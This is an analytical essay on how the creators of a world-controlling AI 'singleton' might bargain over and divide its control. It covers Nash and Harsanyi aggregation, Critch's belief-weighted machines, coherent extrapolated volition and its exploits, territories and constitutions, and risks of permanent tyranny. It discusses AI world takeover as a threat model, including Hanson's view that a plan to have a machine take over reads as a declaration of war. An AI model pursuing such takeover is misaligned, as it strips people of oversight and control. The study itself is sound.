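Neither the number of people on each side nor the merit of their values appears in it. B could be a billion people with admirable aims and A a dozen people with petty ones. Having more people helps a side only if it changes p or c, for example because a billion people can vote, strike or fight. IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies conflict, makes the general point in an essay on war that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not how likely war is.

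Tomasik accepts this consequence, though he regrets it. He imagines a farmer who believes in slavery and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. Since opponents of slavery have nearly all the power, a compromise would be more than 99 per cent against slavery, and perhaps the farmer would get a couple of extra shirts for listening to their arguments. But the same rule would have given slaveholders nearly everything wherever they held nearly all the power.

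*Gains from trade* describes an extreme case of inequality between a republic that spans a galaxy and a slug that possibly owns one leaf. If a bargain gave their wishes equal weight, much of the galaxy's production would go to the slug, and the republic would never agree. The post proposes giving a party's wishes less weight the more it would gain from controlling the other's decisions. The republic could gain only a leaf, while the slug could gain a galaxy, so the republic's wishes would dominate.

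Wei_Dai pointed out in the comments that if two people have linear values and one owns slightly more than the other, this rule gives everything to the richer one. The poorer one would do better by refusing the deal, so the rule can't predict what people would agree to if either is free to refuse. Nash's solution avoids this problem because it never gives anyone less than they would get without a deal.

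### Staff, funders and allies

Like rivals, people who work for a project can bargain with it because the project would do worse without a deal. Nash listed negotiation between an employer and a labour union among his examples of bargaining, alongside trade between two nations.

Suppose that A has linear values and expects to settle with B for 0.59. If A's engineers left, its chance of winning a fight would drop from 0.6 to 0.4, and it could expect only 0.41. So the engineers can reduce what A expects by 0.18 without threatening anybody. If they would get nothing by leaving, the Nash solution splits that amount evenly, and A gives up 0.09 to serve their values. But B would gain the 0.18 that A lost, and might offer them something to leave. With A and B bidding against each other, the engineers could get most of the 0.18.

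A funder who can withdraw money has the same kind of leverage, and so does an allied state that controls a material the project needs. They may be in a better position than an outside rival, because they can damage the project just by ending their support, which is usually easier than fighting.

The engineers could claim far less if A could replace them. Suppose A could hire other engineers after a short delay that lowered its chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.58. A could then expect to settle with B for 0.572, so the first engineers could claim at most 0.018. That is a tenth of what they could claim before, even though their work is just as necessary and just as good.

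Competition can further reduce a contributor's share. For example, a project worth 1 might need its founder and one engineer with a rare skill. If only one engineer has the skill, she and the founder might split the value evenly. If two have it and either would do, they can undercut each other until the one hired gets little more than she could earn elsewhere.

Cooperative game theory, which studies how groups divide what they produce together, offers a gentler answer called the Shapley value. To calculate it, we imagine the parties joining the project one at a time, credit each with whatever their arrival adds, and average over every possible order. The founder would get two-thirds and each engineer a sixth. But the founder and one engineer could then drop the other and keep her sixth. Tomasik warns more generally that with more than two parties, a subgroup may break away from a deal that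 is better for everyone than fighting. The Shapley value is therefore a reasonable standard of fairness here but a poor prediction of what the engineers would get.

The two engineers could regain their leverage by refusing to work unless the founder made a deal with both of them. The founder would then face one indispensable partner again and might have to give up half. Tomasik suggests that individuals with modest wishes could form collective-bargaining units, mainly to avoid the effort of negotiating with each one separately. Such a unit would also stop the founder from playing its members off against one another.

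A project can therefore have thousands of creators and make almost no concessions to them, unless some are hard to replace or willing to act together.

### Parties who are too sure of winning

Whether two parties can reach a bargain depends on how likely each thinks it is to win a fight, and both may believe that they would win. Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100 who can instead fight over it at a cost of $20 each. If each expects an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. If each is certain of victory, each will demand at least $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both.

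This objection is very damaging to the linear case above. Let p be A's estimate of its own chance and r be B's estimate of its own. A deal is possible only if

(p + r)(1 − c) < 1

If a fight would destroy a tenth of what is being divided, a division can satisfy both sides only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than about 1.11. People often make mistakes large enough to exceed that limit. For example, if A correctly puts its chance at 0.60 and B puts its own at 0.52 instead of 0.40, the estimates add up to 1.12 and no division will satisfy both.

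With square-root utility the condition becomes (p² + r²)(1 − c) < 1, which is much easier to meet. B could put its chance of winning at 0.86, more than double the true figure, and both sides would still prefer some split to fighting. Greater destruction also makes a deal easier to reach. If a fight would destroy more than half of everything, even two parties with linear utility who were each certain of winning would prefer some split to fighting.

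Evidence suggests that people in the relevant jobs are overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements that the officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true about 58 per cent of the time. All nineteen groups in the study were overconfident, and 96 per cent of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain of every judgement.

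But these were quick survey answers, mostly about matters of fact, and none of the officials was deciding whether to fight. Careful analysis may produce better results. The article cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit, which were, if anything, underconfident. The article also found that two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. That is encouraging, but there are no earlier contests for permanent control of the world to practise on.

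Fearon argues that a difference of opinion isn't enough to explain why rational parties fight. Two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, each should suspect that the other knows something it doesn't. They could share what they know and settle. They don't because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or to hide it to keep a military advantage.

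His example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its own army had improved. Japan was willing to compromise, but the Russians had no reason to believe announcements about the quality of its forces, and proof would have given away Japan's plans. A project with a secret lead in AI would face the same difficulty, since the most convincing proof of the lead might be what its rivals wanted to copy.

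One side's excessive confidence does not always lead to a fight. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) analysed a model in which one state makes an offer without knowing whether its opponent is strong or weak. A generous offer will satisfy either type of opponent, but a stingy one will satisfy only a weak opponent. War happens only if the first state is confident enough to make the stingy offer and the opponent is in fact strong. If the opponent is weak, it settles on the harsh terms.

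In their model, the first state makes the generous offer only if it is confident enough that its opponent is strong. Suppose a strong opponent would win with probability 0.6 and a weak one with 0.4, and a fight would cost each side 0.05. The first state must then think there is more than a two-in-three chance that the opponent is strong. If a fight would cost each side 0.2, the threshold falls to one in three. So people who know that a struggle over the singleton would be ruinous should offer more, even if they think they would probably win.

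Overconfident parties might also agree to a harmless contest, such as a simulated war, because each would expect to win without anything being destroyed. If the loser kept the agreement, this would prevent a real fight, but the winner would still take everything. Overconfidence is therefore a bigger problem for the claim that a singleton would serve many sets of values than for the claim that its creators would avoid war. Overconfidence matters most when the creators have linear values and expect to lose little by fighting, since slightly overestimating their chances is then enough to make them refuse to share.

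## How a single agency could serve many people's values

Creators who agree to share must still decide how the singleton will carry out their agreement. They could combine their values into one utility function, or tell a machine to work out what they would all want if they understood more. They could also divide the universe into territories, or write a constitution and elect a government. Some of these designs preserve many values, but others can end up serving only one even though everybody had a say.

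### Adding up everyone's values

The obvious way to combine several people's values is the weighted sum described earlier. The economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the main argument for it. His theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. Each person ranks gambles consistently and judges a gamble by its expected utility, the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities.
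2. The agency that acts for these people does the same.
3. If everybody is indifferent between two gambles, so is the agency.

The agency's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the people's utility functions, possibly plus a constant. If the agency must also prefer any gamble that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, every weight is positive. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's proof contains a mistake, but other economists have since proved the theorem in several ways.

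Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why Harsanyi's theorem holds with an example about fruit. Ann would like an apple and Bob a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. In one gamble, a fair coin decides whether both get the fruit they want or both get coconuts. In another, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they want, and the other gets a coconut. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both gambles, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so both are indifferent between the gambles. The agency must therefore be indifferent too. If it counts two coconuts as zero, half the value of pleasing both people must equal half the value of pleasing Ann alone plus half the value of pleasing Bob alone. The value of pleasing both is therefore the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone.

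Someone who cares about equality might object that the first gamble always treats Ann and Bob alike, while the second always leaves only one of them with a coconut. Under the third assumption, the agency cannot take that difference into account. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some critics accept the assumption when outcomes are certain but reject it for gambles.

But an agency that departs from a weighted sum can make everybody worse off. A discussion of the essay *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which applies the theorem to AI, gives a simple example. Two people face three outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 4 to the first person and 4, 1 and 0 to the second. The agency will have to choose either between the first two outcomes or between the last two, with equal probability. If it always picks the outcome where the worse-off person gets the most, it will choose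 the middle outcome both times, and each person can expect 1. If it picks the outcome with the highest total utility, it will choose the first outcome in one case and the last in the other, so each can expect 2.

The theorem does not specify the size of the weights. A creator with nearly all the leverage could insist that their own values get nearly all the weight, and the singleton would still satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions.

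### When a sum serves only one value

A weighted sum counts everybody, but the outcome with the highest total may serve only one of them. Suppose that A has a weight of 0.6 and B has 0.4, that both have linear values, and that they want the same resources for incompatible purposes. If A gets a share x, the total is

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x

which is highest when x = 1. A gets everything. The same would happen if A's weight were 0.51, because each galaxy adds slightly more to the total when it goes to A, and this never changes however many galaxies A already has.

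Diminishing values lead to a different result. If each party's utility is the square root of its share, the agency maximises

0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x)

Each extra galaxy now matters less to A than the last one did, so the agency stops giving galaxies to A when the next one would add as much to the total if it went to B. At that point, the ratio of their shares equals the square of the ratio of their weights, or 2.25 to 1. A's share is about 0.69 and B's is about 0.31.

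Weights are therefore different from shares, and creators who confused them could make a serious mistake. In the earlier worked example, the Nash bargaining solution gave parties with square-root utilities shares of about 0.60 and 0.40. To get the same division from a weighted sum, they would need weights of about 0.55 and 0.45.

The linear parties in that example agreed on shares of 0.59 and 0.41, but weights cannot produce that result. A gets everything if its weight is above one half and nothing if it is below. At exactly one half, every division has the same weighted total, so the agency has no reason to choose 0.59 over any other share.

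Critch (2017) discusses a general version of this problem in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, a paper about machines that act for more than one party. He suggests changing the parties' utility functions very slightly so that they have diminishing returns. This would work in principle, but only if the weights were very precise. Suppose the last galaxy a party received counted 2 per cent less than the first. Party A would still get everything if its weight were above about 0.505, and nothing if it were below about 0.495.

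Linear parties could instead use a lottery that gives A's values a 59 per cent chance of getting everything. The discussion of Harsanyi's theorem includes a case where only a lottery would work. One party is satisfied only if at least 90 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other only if at least 90 per cent becomes staples. Each would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a fight. Both would do better with a coin toss, but an agency that maximises expected utility can't strictly prefer a toss to both of its possible results, because the toss's expected utility is halfway between theirs. So the parties would have to toss the coin first and then build an agency for the winner.

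Linear parties need a fixed division to keep both values, with the agency spending 59 per cent of all resources on A's values and the rest on B's. Both parties are indifferent between this division and a lottery with the same odds, but the agency is not. This breaks Harsanyi's third assumption, though neither party loses anything as a result.

A weighted sum can still serve several linear values if the parties want different resources. With weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the agency gives B anything worth more than 1.5 times as much to B as to A. In Tomasik's example, one faction wants planets and another wants stars, so each could get most of what it wants. But a party with a weight of 0.01 would receive only things it valued at least 99 times as much as its rival did.

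### Parties who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the theorem fails when people's probabilities differ. The creators of a singleton would almost certainly disagree about probabilities, and Critch worked out what an efficient bargain between them would look like.

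In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split.

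No fixed weights can produce this result. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour. Above that range she gets the whole cake, and below it Bob does. At the two boundaries the robot is indifferent between two of these choices, but Critch shows that those weights can't produce the result either.

He proved that an efficient machine must judge each action by

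w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

Here w is a party's starting weight, P is the probability that the party gave in advance to everything the machine has observed, and E is the utility that the party would expect from the action. "Efficient" means that no other plan would be better for one party by its own estimate without being worse for the other. The machine therefore uses each party's own beliefs to decide what is good for that party, and it moves weight towards whichever party predicted its observations better.

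Suppose that A and B start with equal weights, and an event happens that A had given a probability of 0.9 and B had given 0.3. Multiplying the weights by these probabilities gives 0.45 and 0.15. The new weights are 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling so that they add up to one. B had reason to agree to this in advance, because B thought the event unlikely, and B's weight would have risen to 0.875 if it had not happened.

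The proof treats the starting weights as the odds of an imaginary coin toss. If the coin lands one way, A is right about the world and A's values count. If it lands the other way, the same is true of B. When the machine observes what A predicted, the probability that the coin landed A's way rises, so the machine gives A's values more weight. The coin is a mathematical device, and nobody has to believe that good forecasters have better values. If the machine adjusted the weights in any other way, the parties could find another bet that both wanted to make.

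*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) restates the result and shows that Harsanyi's fixed weights are the special case in which the parties have the same beliefs. It also suggests that explicit bets could make a shared AI system more attractive and so help prevent an arms race between nations. The overconfident parties who each demanded too much to divide the universe could use such bets to let the machine's later observations decide which of them is right, instead of fighting over it.

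But these bets can destroy the variety that the bargain was meant to protect. After the event in the example, square-root parties would divide resources 90 to 10 instead of evenly. After a second event that each party had predicted as well or as badly as the first, the division would be about 99 to 1. If linear parties wanted the same resources, the first event alone would give A everything, since A's weight would already be above one half. A party that gave an event no chance would lose all its weight if the event happened. Overconfident people would be the most eager to make these bets and would tend to lose them.

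It is also unclear whether the agency should honour an agreement that depends on somebody being wrong. Economists call such agreement *spurious unanimity*. Alice and Bob both like the cake bet only because they disagree about the colour. The usual condition is that society should follow unanimous preferences. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds a second, that society may rank one option at least as high as another only if at least one person does. The paper proves that a society can meet both conditions and respect everybody's preferences only if everyone starts with the same single set of probabilities.

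Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice knew that Bob had seen evidence she hadn't, she might want to learn from him instead of betting against him, and might trade some of her weight for his information. Parties might also lie about their beliefs or their fallbacks to get better terms. The creators could avoid betting on the facts by keeping the weights fixed and using the machine's own probabilities, which might be more accurate than anybody's. The agency would then give people what they would want if they had its information.

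### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, took that idea much further. His proposal, usually called CEV, is a later version of the "collective volition" that Hibbard criticised. The machine would work out what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be, and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed.

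Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. In a harder case, Fred wants to murder Steve but hopes to lose his hatred. If he would be horrified by the wish to murder after losing that hatred, Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of his volition.

Agreement grows as more people share a wish and hold it more strongly, and shrinks as others oppose it. Yudkowsky rejects a simple majority vote, and says that a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. The machine would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, a chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying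 existing cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

Where people's wishes conflicted, the machine would mostly leave people alone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives an example in which nearly everyone would still object to being turned into paperclips but people would disagree about pizza toppings. The machine should then prevent anyone from being turned into paperclips and let people choose their own toppings. CEV could therefore preserve many values without giving any of them a fixed share. This approach helps less when two groups want the same galaxy for different purposes, because the stronger group could take it if the machine left them alone.

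The argument for including everyone is partly about fairness and partly, as with the earlier collective volition, about avoiding a fight over the machine's design. Arbital compares the problem to a dispute between two scientists over the mass of an electron. Neither would want a machine built with the other's figure or with one in between, but both might agree to let the machine work out the answer from the evidence. In the same way, Alice and Bob might agree to a procedure before knowing what it would produce. If Alice asked Carol to support a machine that served only Alice's wishes, Carol would have no reason to prefer it to one that served Bob's. A machine that took account of everyone would be the obvious choice for all three.

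On this account, every living human would count because humans have power over whether the project succeeds, but animals would not count. Defenders of CEV have argued that animals neither pay for the project nor give it permission to go ahead, and won't get angry if somebody tries to take over the world. Animals would be protected only if enough people wanted it.

If people are included because of their power, it's hard to see why everyone should have equal weight. A head of state can do far more to help or stop the project than a subsistence farmer, so a bargain would probably give the head of state more. Defenders of equal weight reply that it is the simplest rule and therefore the easiest to agree on. If one group won extra weight, every other group would want it too, and the negotiations might fail and lead to a race. This argument could persuade powerful people who would lose heavily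 in a race, but someone who expected to win would need another reason to accept the same weight as a farmer.

CEV would also be very hard to build. Arbital recommends it for a second advanced machine, after a more limited one has removed the immediate danger. Alice and the others would have to agree on it in advance and set up checks to make sure whoever controlled the later machine kept to the plan.

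### Rules that allow harm to a minority

Thomas Cederborg has argued that many rules for combining people's wishes would let some people use a machine to hurt others. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* begins with the Condorcet criterion from voting theory, which requires that if one option would beat every other in a two-way vote, it must win. Suppose that 51 per cent of people agree about everything, and think it would be mildly pleasant if the machine hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. Any machine that meets the criterion would then hurt them. In ordinary politics, such a majority would face courts, resistance and perhaps civil war, so people who barely cared about the policy would drop it. If a singleton could carry it out without hardship or risk to the majority, they would have no such reason to drop it.

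Yudkowsky's rule counts how strongly people feel, which protects the 49 per cent in this case because their terror outweighs the majority's mild pleasure. But the designers would need a common scale for different people's feelings, and some scales are easy to exploit. One method rescales everyone's utilities so that they have the same variance across all the options. Cederborg's counterexample is Bob, who gives the highest possible utility to one option and the lowest to all the others. With N options, rescaling puts Bob's favourite about √N units above everything else. A person whose utilities are spread evenly has only about 3.5 units between the best and worst options. If there were 10²² options, Bob's gap would be 10¹¹ units, while the gaps of eight billion ordinary people would add up to about 3 × 10¹⁰, so Bob's favourite would be chosen even if everyone else ranked it last.

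The designers could stop Bob by making everyone's scale run from 0 to 1. This would usually protect the 49 per cent too, but a smaller minority would still be in danger. A choice that moved 1 per cent of people from the top of the scale to the bottom would still raise the total if each of the other 99 per cent gained slightly more than a hundredth of the scale.

Another version of CEV lets delegates negotiate on people's behalf. If they fail to agree, the machine picks a person at random and does what that person wants. This gives small groups some leverage, because everyone has a chance of winning the draw. Cederborg noticed that it gives the most leverage to people who want to hurt others. Suppose that 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everybody else, and that this hell would be a hundred times as bad as the best future would be good. Even if every other winner of the draw would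 create that best future, an ordinary person's fallback would be

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

For that person, a future worth nothing would be better than the draw, so the cruel 1 per cent could demand nearly everything in return for not creating their hell.

Yudkowsky accepted this point in a note he added to the Arbital article in 2023. He said it was more than enough reason not to start the negotiations from a random draw, and that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, perhaps including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

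One possible repair is to forbid the delegates to choose anything that makes somebody worse off than before, but with billions of people, almost any change hurts someone. A participant in the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem observed that a kidnapper is worse off when his victim goes free. Cederborg concludes that no action would pass this test, including doing nothing. If the designers removed the random draw and let the majority decide, the 51 per cent could again do whatever they liked to the rest.

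He thinks these rules all fail because none of them gives each person meaningful influence over what the machine wants to do to *her*. His examples don't prove that every collective rule must fail, since designers could combine a rule with absolute limits on what the machine may do to anyone. But he argues that a very clever machine that wanted to hurt someone would be good at finding ways around such limits, so it would be safer to keep the machine from wanting to hurt her.

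### Territories and constitutions

Dividing territory avoids the need to combine everyone's values. Each party receives part of the universe to run as it likes, while the singleton guards the borders and stops anyone from building weapons that could be used to overthrow the singleton. This is a practical form of the fixed division that linear parties need. It also requires very little agreement about what is good, because no party has to understand or approve of what another does with its galaxies.

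The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 is one historical precedent on a smaller scale. It let lay princes in the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their own lands. Subjects who disliked their prince's choice had to conform or leave. The settlement preserved two faiths that had been fighting each other, but it offered nothing to Calvinists or Anabaptists, who had no prince at the negotiations able to insist on their inclusion.

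Dividing the universe into territories works badly for people who care about what happens everywhere. Suppose an animal welfarist controls half of the universe and another group fills the other half with suffering animals. If she thinks that half is as bad as her own is good, she will consider the outcome no better than an empty universe. She might accept less territory in return for a ban on cruelty throughout the universe.

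A constitution could supply such a rule by giving everyone certain rights, such as freedom from torture and freedom to leave, and letting an elected government decide the rest. The 51 per cent in Cederborg's example could then not vote to torture the others. Rights can also guarantee resources. If the constitution reserved a tenth of all resources for each of the two linear parties with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, maximising the weighted sum would give A nine tenths instead of everything.

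Elections add much less protection for a small group. If two large parties each have 45 per cent of the seats, a party with 10 per cent can bargain with both and may win substantial concessions. If one party has 60 per cent, it can ignore the others as long as it stays united. Freedom of speech and worship would help the minority to persuade people and to live by its own values, but would not give it control of any galaxies.

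The people who write a constitution may also use it to protect something cruel. In 1787, the framers of the United States Constitution barred Congress from prohibiting the import of slaves before 1808, as a concession to states whose support they wanted. The enslaved people had no delegates at the convention. Even a genuine bargain among people with different values can make those outside it worse off.

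A constitution would also need protection against attempts to change it, perhaps through clauses that no ordinary majority could amend. Unlike a fixed utility function, it would let people correct some of their mistakes, but the power to amend it would also let later majorities take away what a minority had won.

### What a small minority would receive

Suppose a minority makes up 1 per cent of the population and has 1 per cent of the bargaining power, while everyone else shares a rival set of values.

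| Design | What the minority receives | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Nothing if values are linear, and about 0.01 per cent of resources if they follow the square root | A small weight may buy almost nothing |
| Lottery | A 1 per cent chance of everything | It will almost certainly lose |
| Shifting weights | More if it predicts well, less if it predicts badly | A few mistakes could remove its influence |
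| Coherent extrapolated volition | Some protection from what it strongly opposes, but no fixed share | The result depends on how the machine measures agreement |
| Majority rule | Whatever the majority allows | The majority may choose to hurt it |
| Division of territory | 1 per cent of resources for certain | It cannot control what happens elsewhere |
| Constitution | Its guaranteed rights and whatever it wins in politics | It may lose every vote |

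With square-root values, the weighted sum and the lottery are each worth about 0.01 to the minority, on a scale where having everything is worth 1. A guaranteed 1 per cent of resources is worth ten times as much, 0.10. The majority's remaining 99 per cent is worth 0.995 to it. A small minority with diminishing values should therefore press hard for a fixed share, and a majority with the same kind of values could grant one and lose little.

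A linear minority would have no such reason to prefer the fixed share to the lottery. Shifting weights might even suit it, if it trusted its own judgement. If five events happened that it had each given three times the probability the majority did, its weight would rise from 0.01 to about 0.71, and the agency would give it everything.

A minority that fears persecution has more reason to want rights that apply everywhere, whatever its share of the territory, because some of its members may live or be born in other people's territory.

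## The case for keeping several powers, and the reply that competition erodes everyone's values

A minority that trusts none of these designs might prefer no singleton. In a multipolar world, several independent powers persist and none can overrule the rest, so different values can survive without anyone having to grant others a share. The usual reply is that independent powers compete and that, given enough time, competition erodes the values of all of them.

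### If the only government goes bad

Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form, but he acknowledges that any government can go bad, and that if a singleton does, the whole civilisation does too. A bad singleton would lack the outside checks that exist when one state among many stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. A rival may overtake or invade such a state, some of its people can emigrate, inventions from abroad eventually reach those who stay, and reformers can point to a country where life is better.

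Suppose, for illustration, that every government has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny. Under a world government, there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone ends up living under one. With five states of equal population that face this risk independently, the chance that all five become tyrannies is one in 100,000. But the chance that at least one does is about 41 per cent, and the expected share of people living under tyranny is still 10 per cent. Separate states are therefore better for avoiding tyranny everywhere, worse for avoiding it anywhere, and no different for reducing the expected share of people who live under it.

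Separate states have a bigger advantage if tyrannies can recover. Let h be the chance each year that a free state becomes a tyranny, and r the chance each year that a tyranny becomes free again. In the long run, the share of states under tyranny settles around

h ÷ (h + r)

If h is one in a thousand and r is one in fifty, that is about 5 per cent. If r is zero, it is 100 per cent, because a state that falls never recovers. Everything on Bostrom's list raises r, and a singleton would have none of those things.

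The economist Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, gave historical reasons to expect a very low r under a totalitarian world government. As 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises his argument, totalitarian regimes have ended because foreign armies defeated them or new leaders loosened control. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and if medicine could stop its leaders from ageing, it might have no new leaders either.

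Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* quotes a long passage in which Caplan adds that the rulers would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible. They could no longer borrow ideas from freer countries, but they wouldn't need to, since there would be nobody to fall behind. Stagnation might even suit them, because a ruler can follow the rule "Avoid all change" without working out which changes threaten the regime.

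Their subjects would lose just as much. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, cites the Soviet bloc, where the example of freer societies made people restless and encouraged the reforms that brought the system down. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that nobody could escape a global state by moving abroad. This objection comes from a supporter of free trade and a strong presumption in favour of open borders, not from a nationalist.

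On the economics site Econlib (2008), Caplan repeated his chapter's estimate of a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government that lasts a thousand years or more. He warned people who want countries to unite against global dangers that "unification itself is the greater threat", but added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. His figure is a guess, since nobody has ever observed a world government. When Caplan posted an extract from his work on Econlib (2005), a reader suggested ancient Egypt as a state that lasted for thousands of years with little outside pressure. But Egypt's dynasties fell repeatedly and foreigners conquered it more than once, so it is better evidence for lasting customs than for a lasting regime.

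Caplan's argument is about tyranny, but a singleton need not begin as one. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies within its borders. People in a badly run region could move to a better one, and reformers could cite the better one as an example. This would restore some of the benefits of having rival powers, but only while the central power allowed it. 80,000 Hours observes that a would-be permanent tyranny must first dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. Founding a shared singleton would complete the first of these steps for any later tyrant who took it over.

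### The fight to create one

Someone who would be happy to live under a good singleton may still fear what people would do to get one. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about this in *Total Tech Wars* and *Singletons Rule OK*, two posts from their 2008 debate. Hanson was worried about *total war*, in which each side believes that the other will settle for nothing less than complete victory and that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Each side therefore refuses to cooperate and tolerates little dissent or luxury at home. Hanson thought such a war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does.

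Hanson pointed out that most conflicts take place within systems of peace and property, where the winners rarely do the losers much harm. A major new technology makes this easy to doubt, because it disrupts the existing order, giving hope to whoever is behind and frightening whoever is ahead. Governments have wasted a great deal of money on technology races, partly because they overrate the advantage of coming first.

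Yudkowsky answered that whether a winner can take everything depends on how the technology progresses. If progress is smooth, nobody can pull far enough ahead. If it is steeper, a party that hoards its discoveries can outgrow everyone else, but sharing them prevents this. If there is a cliff, one further discovery lets somebody take over the world, even if everyone has shared everything up to that point. Beliefs like those Hanson feared could be self-fulfilling only where progress was steep but had no cliff. Yudkowsky thought this was probably true of nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules, but that AI had a cliff.

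That doesn't answer Hanson's worry, because rivals who expect the leader to reach a cliff have a strong reason to attack before it gets there. Yudkowsky protested that he was only writing a computer program and that he cooperated with the world every time he went to the supermarket. Hanson replied that a plan to build a machine and have it take over the world sounded to him like a declaration of total war. He compared it to announcing that you will squash an ant when you have badly underestimated the ant. If machines can't take over easily, people who announce such plans could start a serious conflict for nothing.

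Concessions could make such a conflict less likely, and Yudkowsky cited coherent extrapolated volition as his attempt to defuse it. Hanson allowed that a project might gather as large a coalition as possible and design its machine not to favour the coalition. He said he might well join if he accepted Yudkowsky's assumptions. He also thought it wasn't obvious that people would reject a singleton if they could choose what sort to have. These views put him closer to Yudkowsky than his talk of total war suggests.

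Yudkowsky found a world without a singleton abhorrent. If many parties could each attack any of the others, they would all spend enormous resources on defence. Nobody could stop the owner of a remote star system from filling it with captive minds and torturing them. He concluded that a satisfactory future needs at least some lasting, universal rules, even without a singleton. Another participant suggested that a hundred concerned neighbours could threaten the torturer with giant lasers. That might work if they knew what he was doing and cared enough to act. But if they all shared a moral code and reliably enforced it, they would be close to one of Bostrom's examples of a singleton.

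The two sides were still arguing in 2025. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, a four-hour conversation that the Foresight Institute subtitled "Similar premises, opposite conclusions", Yudkowsky warned of catastrophe if nobody controls artificial general intelligence. Miller, a computer scientist, wanted to decentralise power and preserve human institutions as AI develops.

### A future that almost no one would choose

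Yudkowsky's remark about defence spending points to a deeper problem, which could arise even if none of the powers were cruel. Assadi calls a future *evolutionary* if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future isn't necessarily bad. Assadi treats an outcome as chosen if the dominant parties could have agreed on it beforehand, so a shared singleton would count as chosen even if it was a compromise and nobody's first choice.

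Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. A given area of land feeds more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, until nearly everyone lived by it. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it. Agriculture eventually made modern wealth possible, but only after the hunter-gatherers' way of life had almost disappeared.

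Hanson's paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) extends this reasoning to space. The commons are all the stars and planets that nobody has claimed. Colonists who reach a new star system can use its resources to live as they please or to launch more ships. Those who stop to enjoy what they have found send out fewer ships, or send them later. Since nothing travels faster than light, a government back home can't overtake colonists who are already moving at close to that speed. So the frontier fills with the descendants of people who put the most into launching ships, and they use up one system after another to stay ahead. They might all prefer to slow down and keep more for themselves, but any group that did so alone would lose its place at the frontier.

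A toy calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose two groups, the gardeners and the racers, start with one star system each. In each generation, the gardeners spend part of each system's resources on things they care about and use the rest to found two new colonies. The racers spend everything on expansion and found three. After ten generations, the racers have about 58 frontier colonies for each one the gardeners have, and after twenty they have more than 3,000.

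One participant in the 2008 debate doubted that there would be time for much evolution. Even with 10²² stars to settle, a civilisation that doubles in each generation needs only about 73 generations to reach them all. This is a good objection to any account in which new traits must first arise by chance, but it is much weaker if the first settlers already differ in how much they spend on expansion. The racers would need only 46 generations to found 10²² colonies, and by then they would outnumber the gardeners by more than a hundred million to one. Both figures assume that growth stays exponential, but in practice it would slow once the only empty systems lay at the outer edge.

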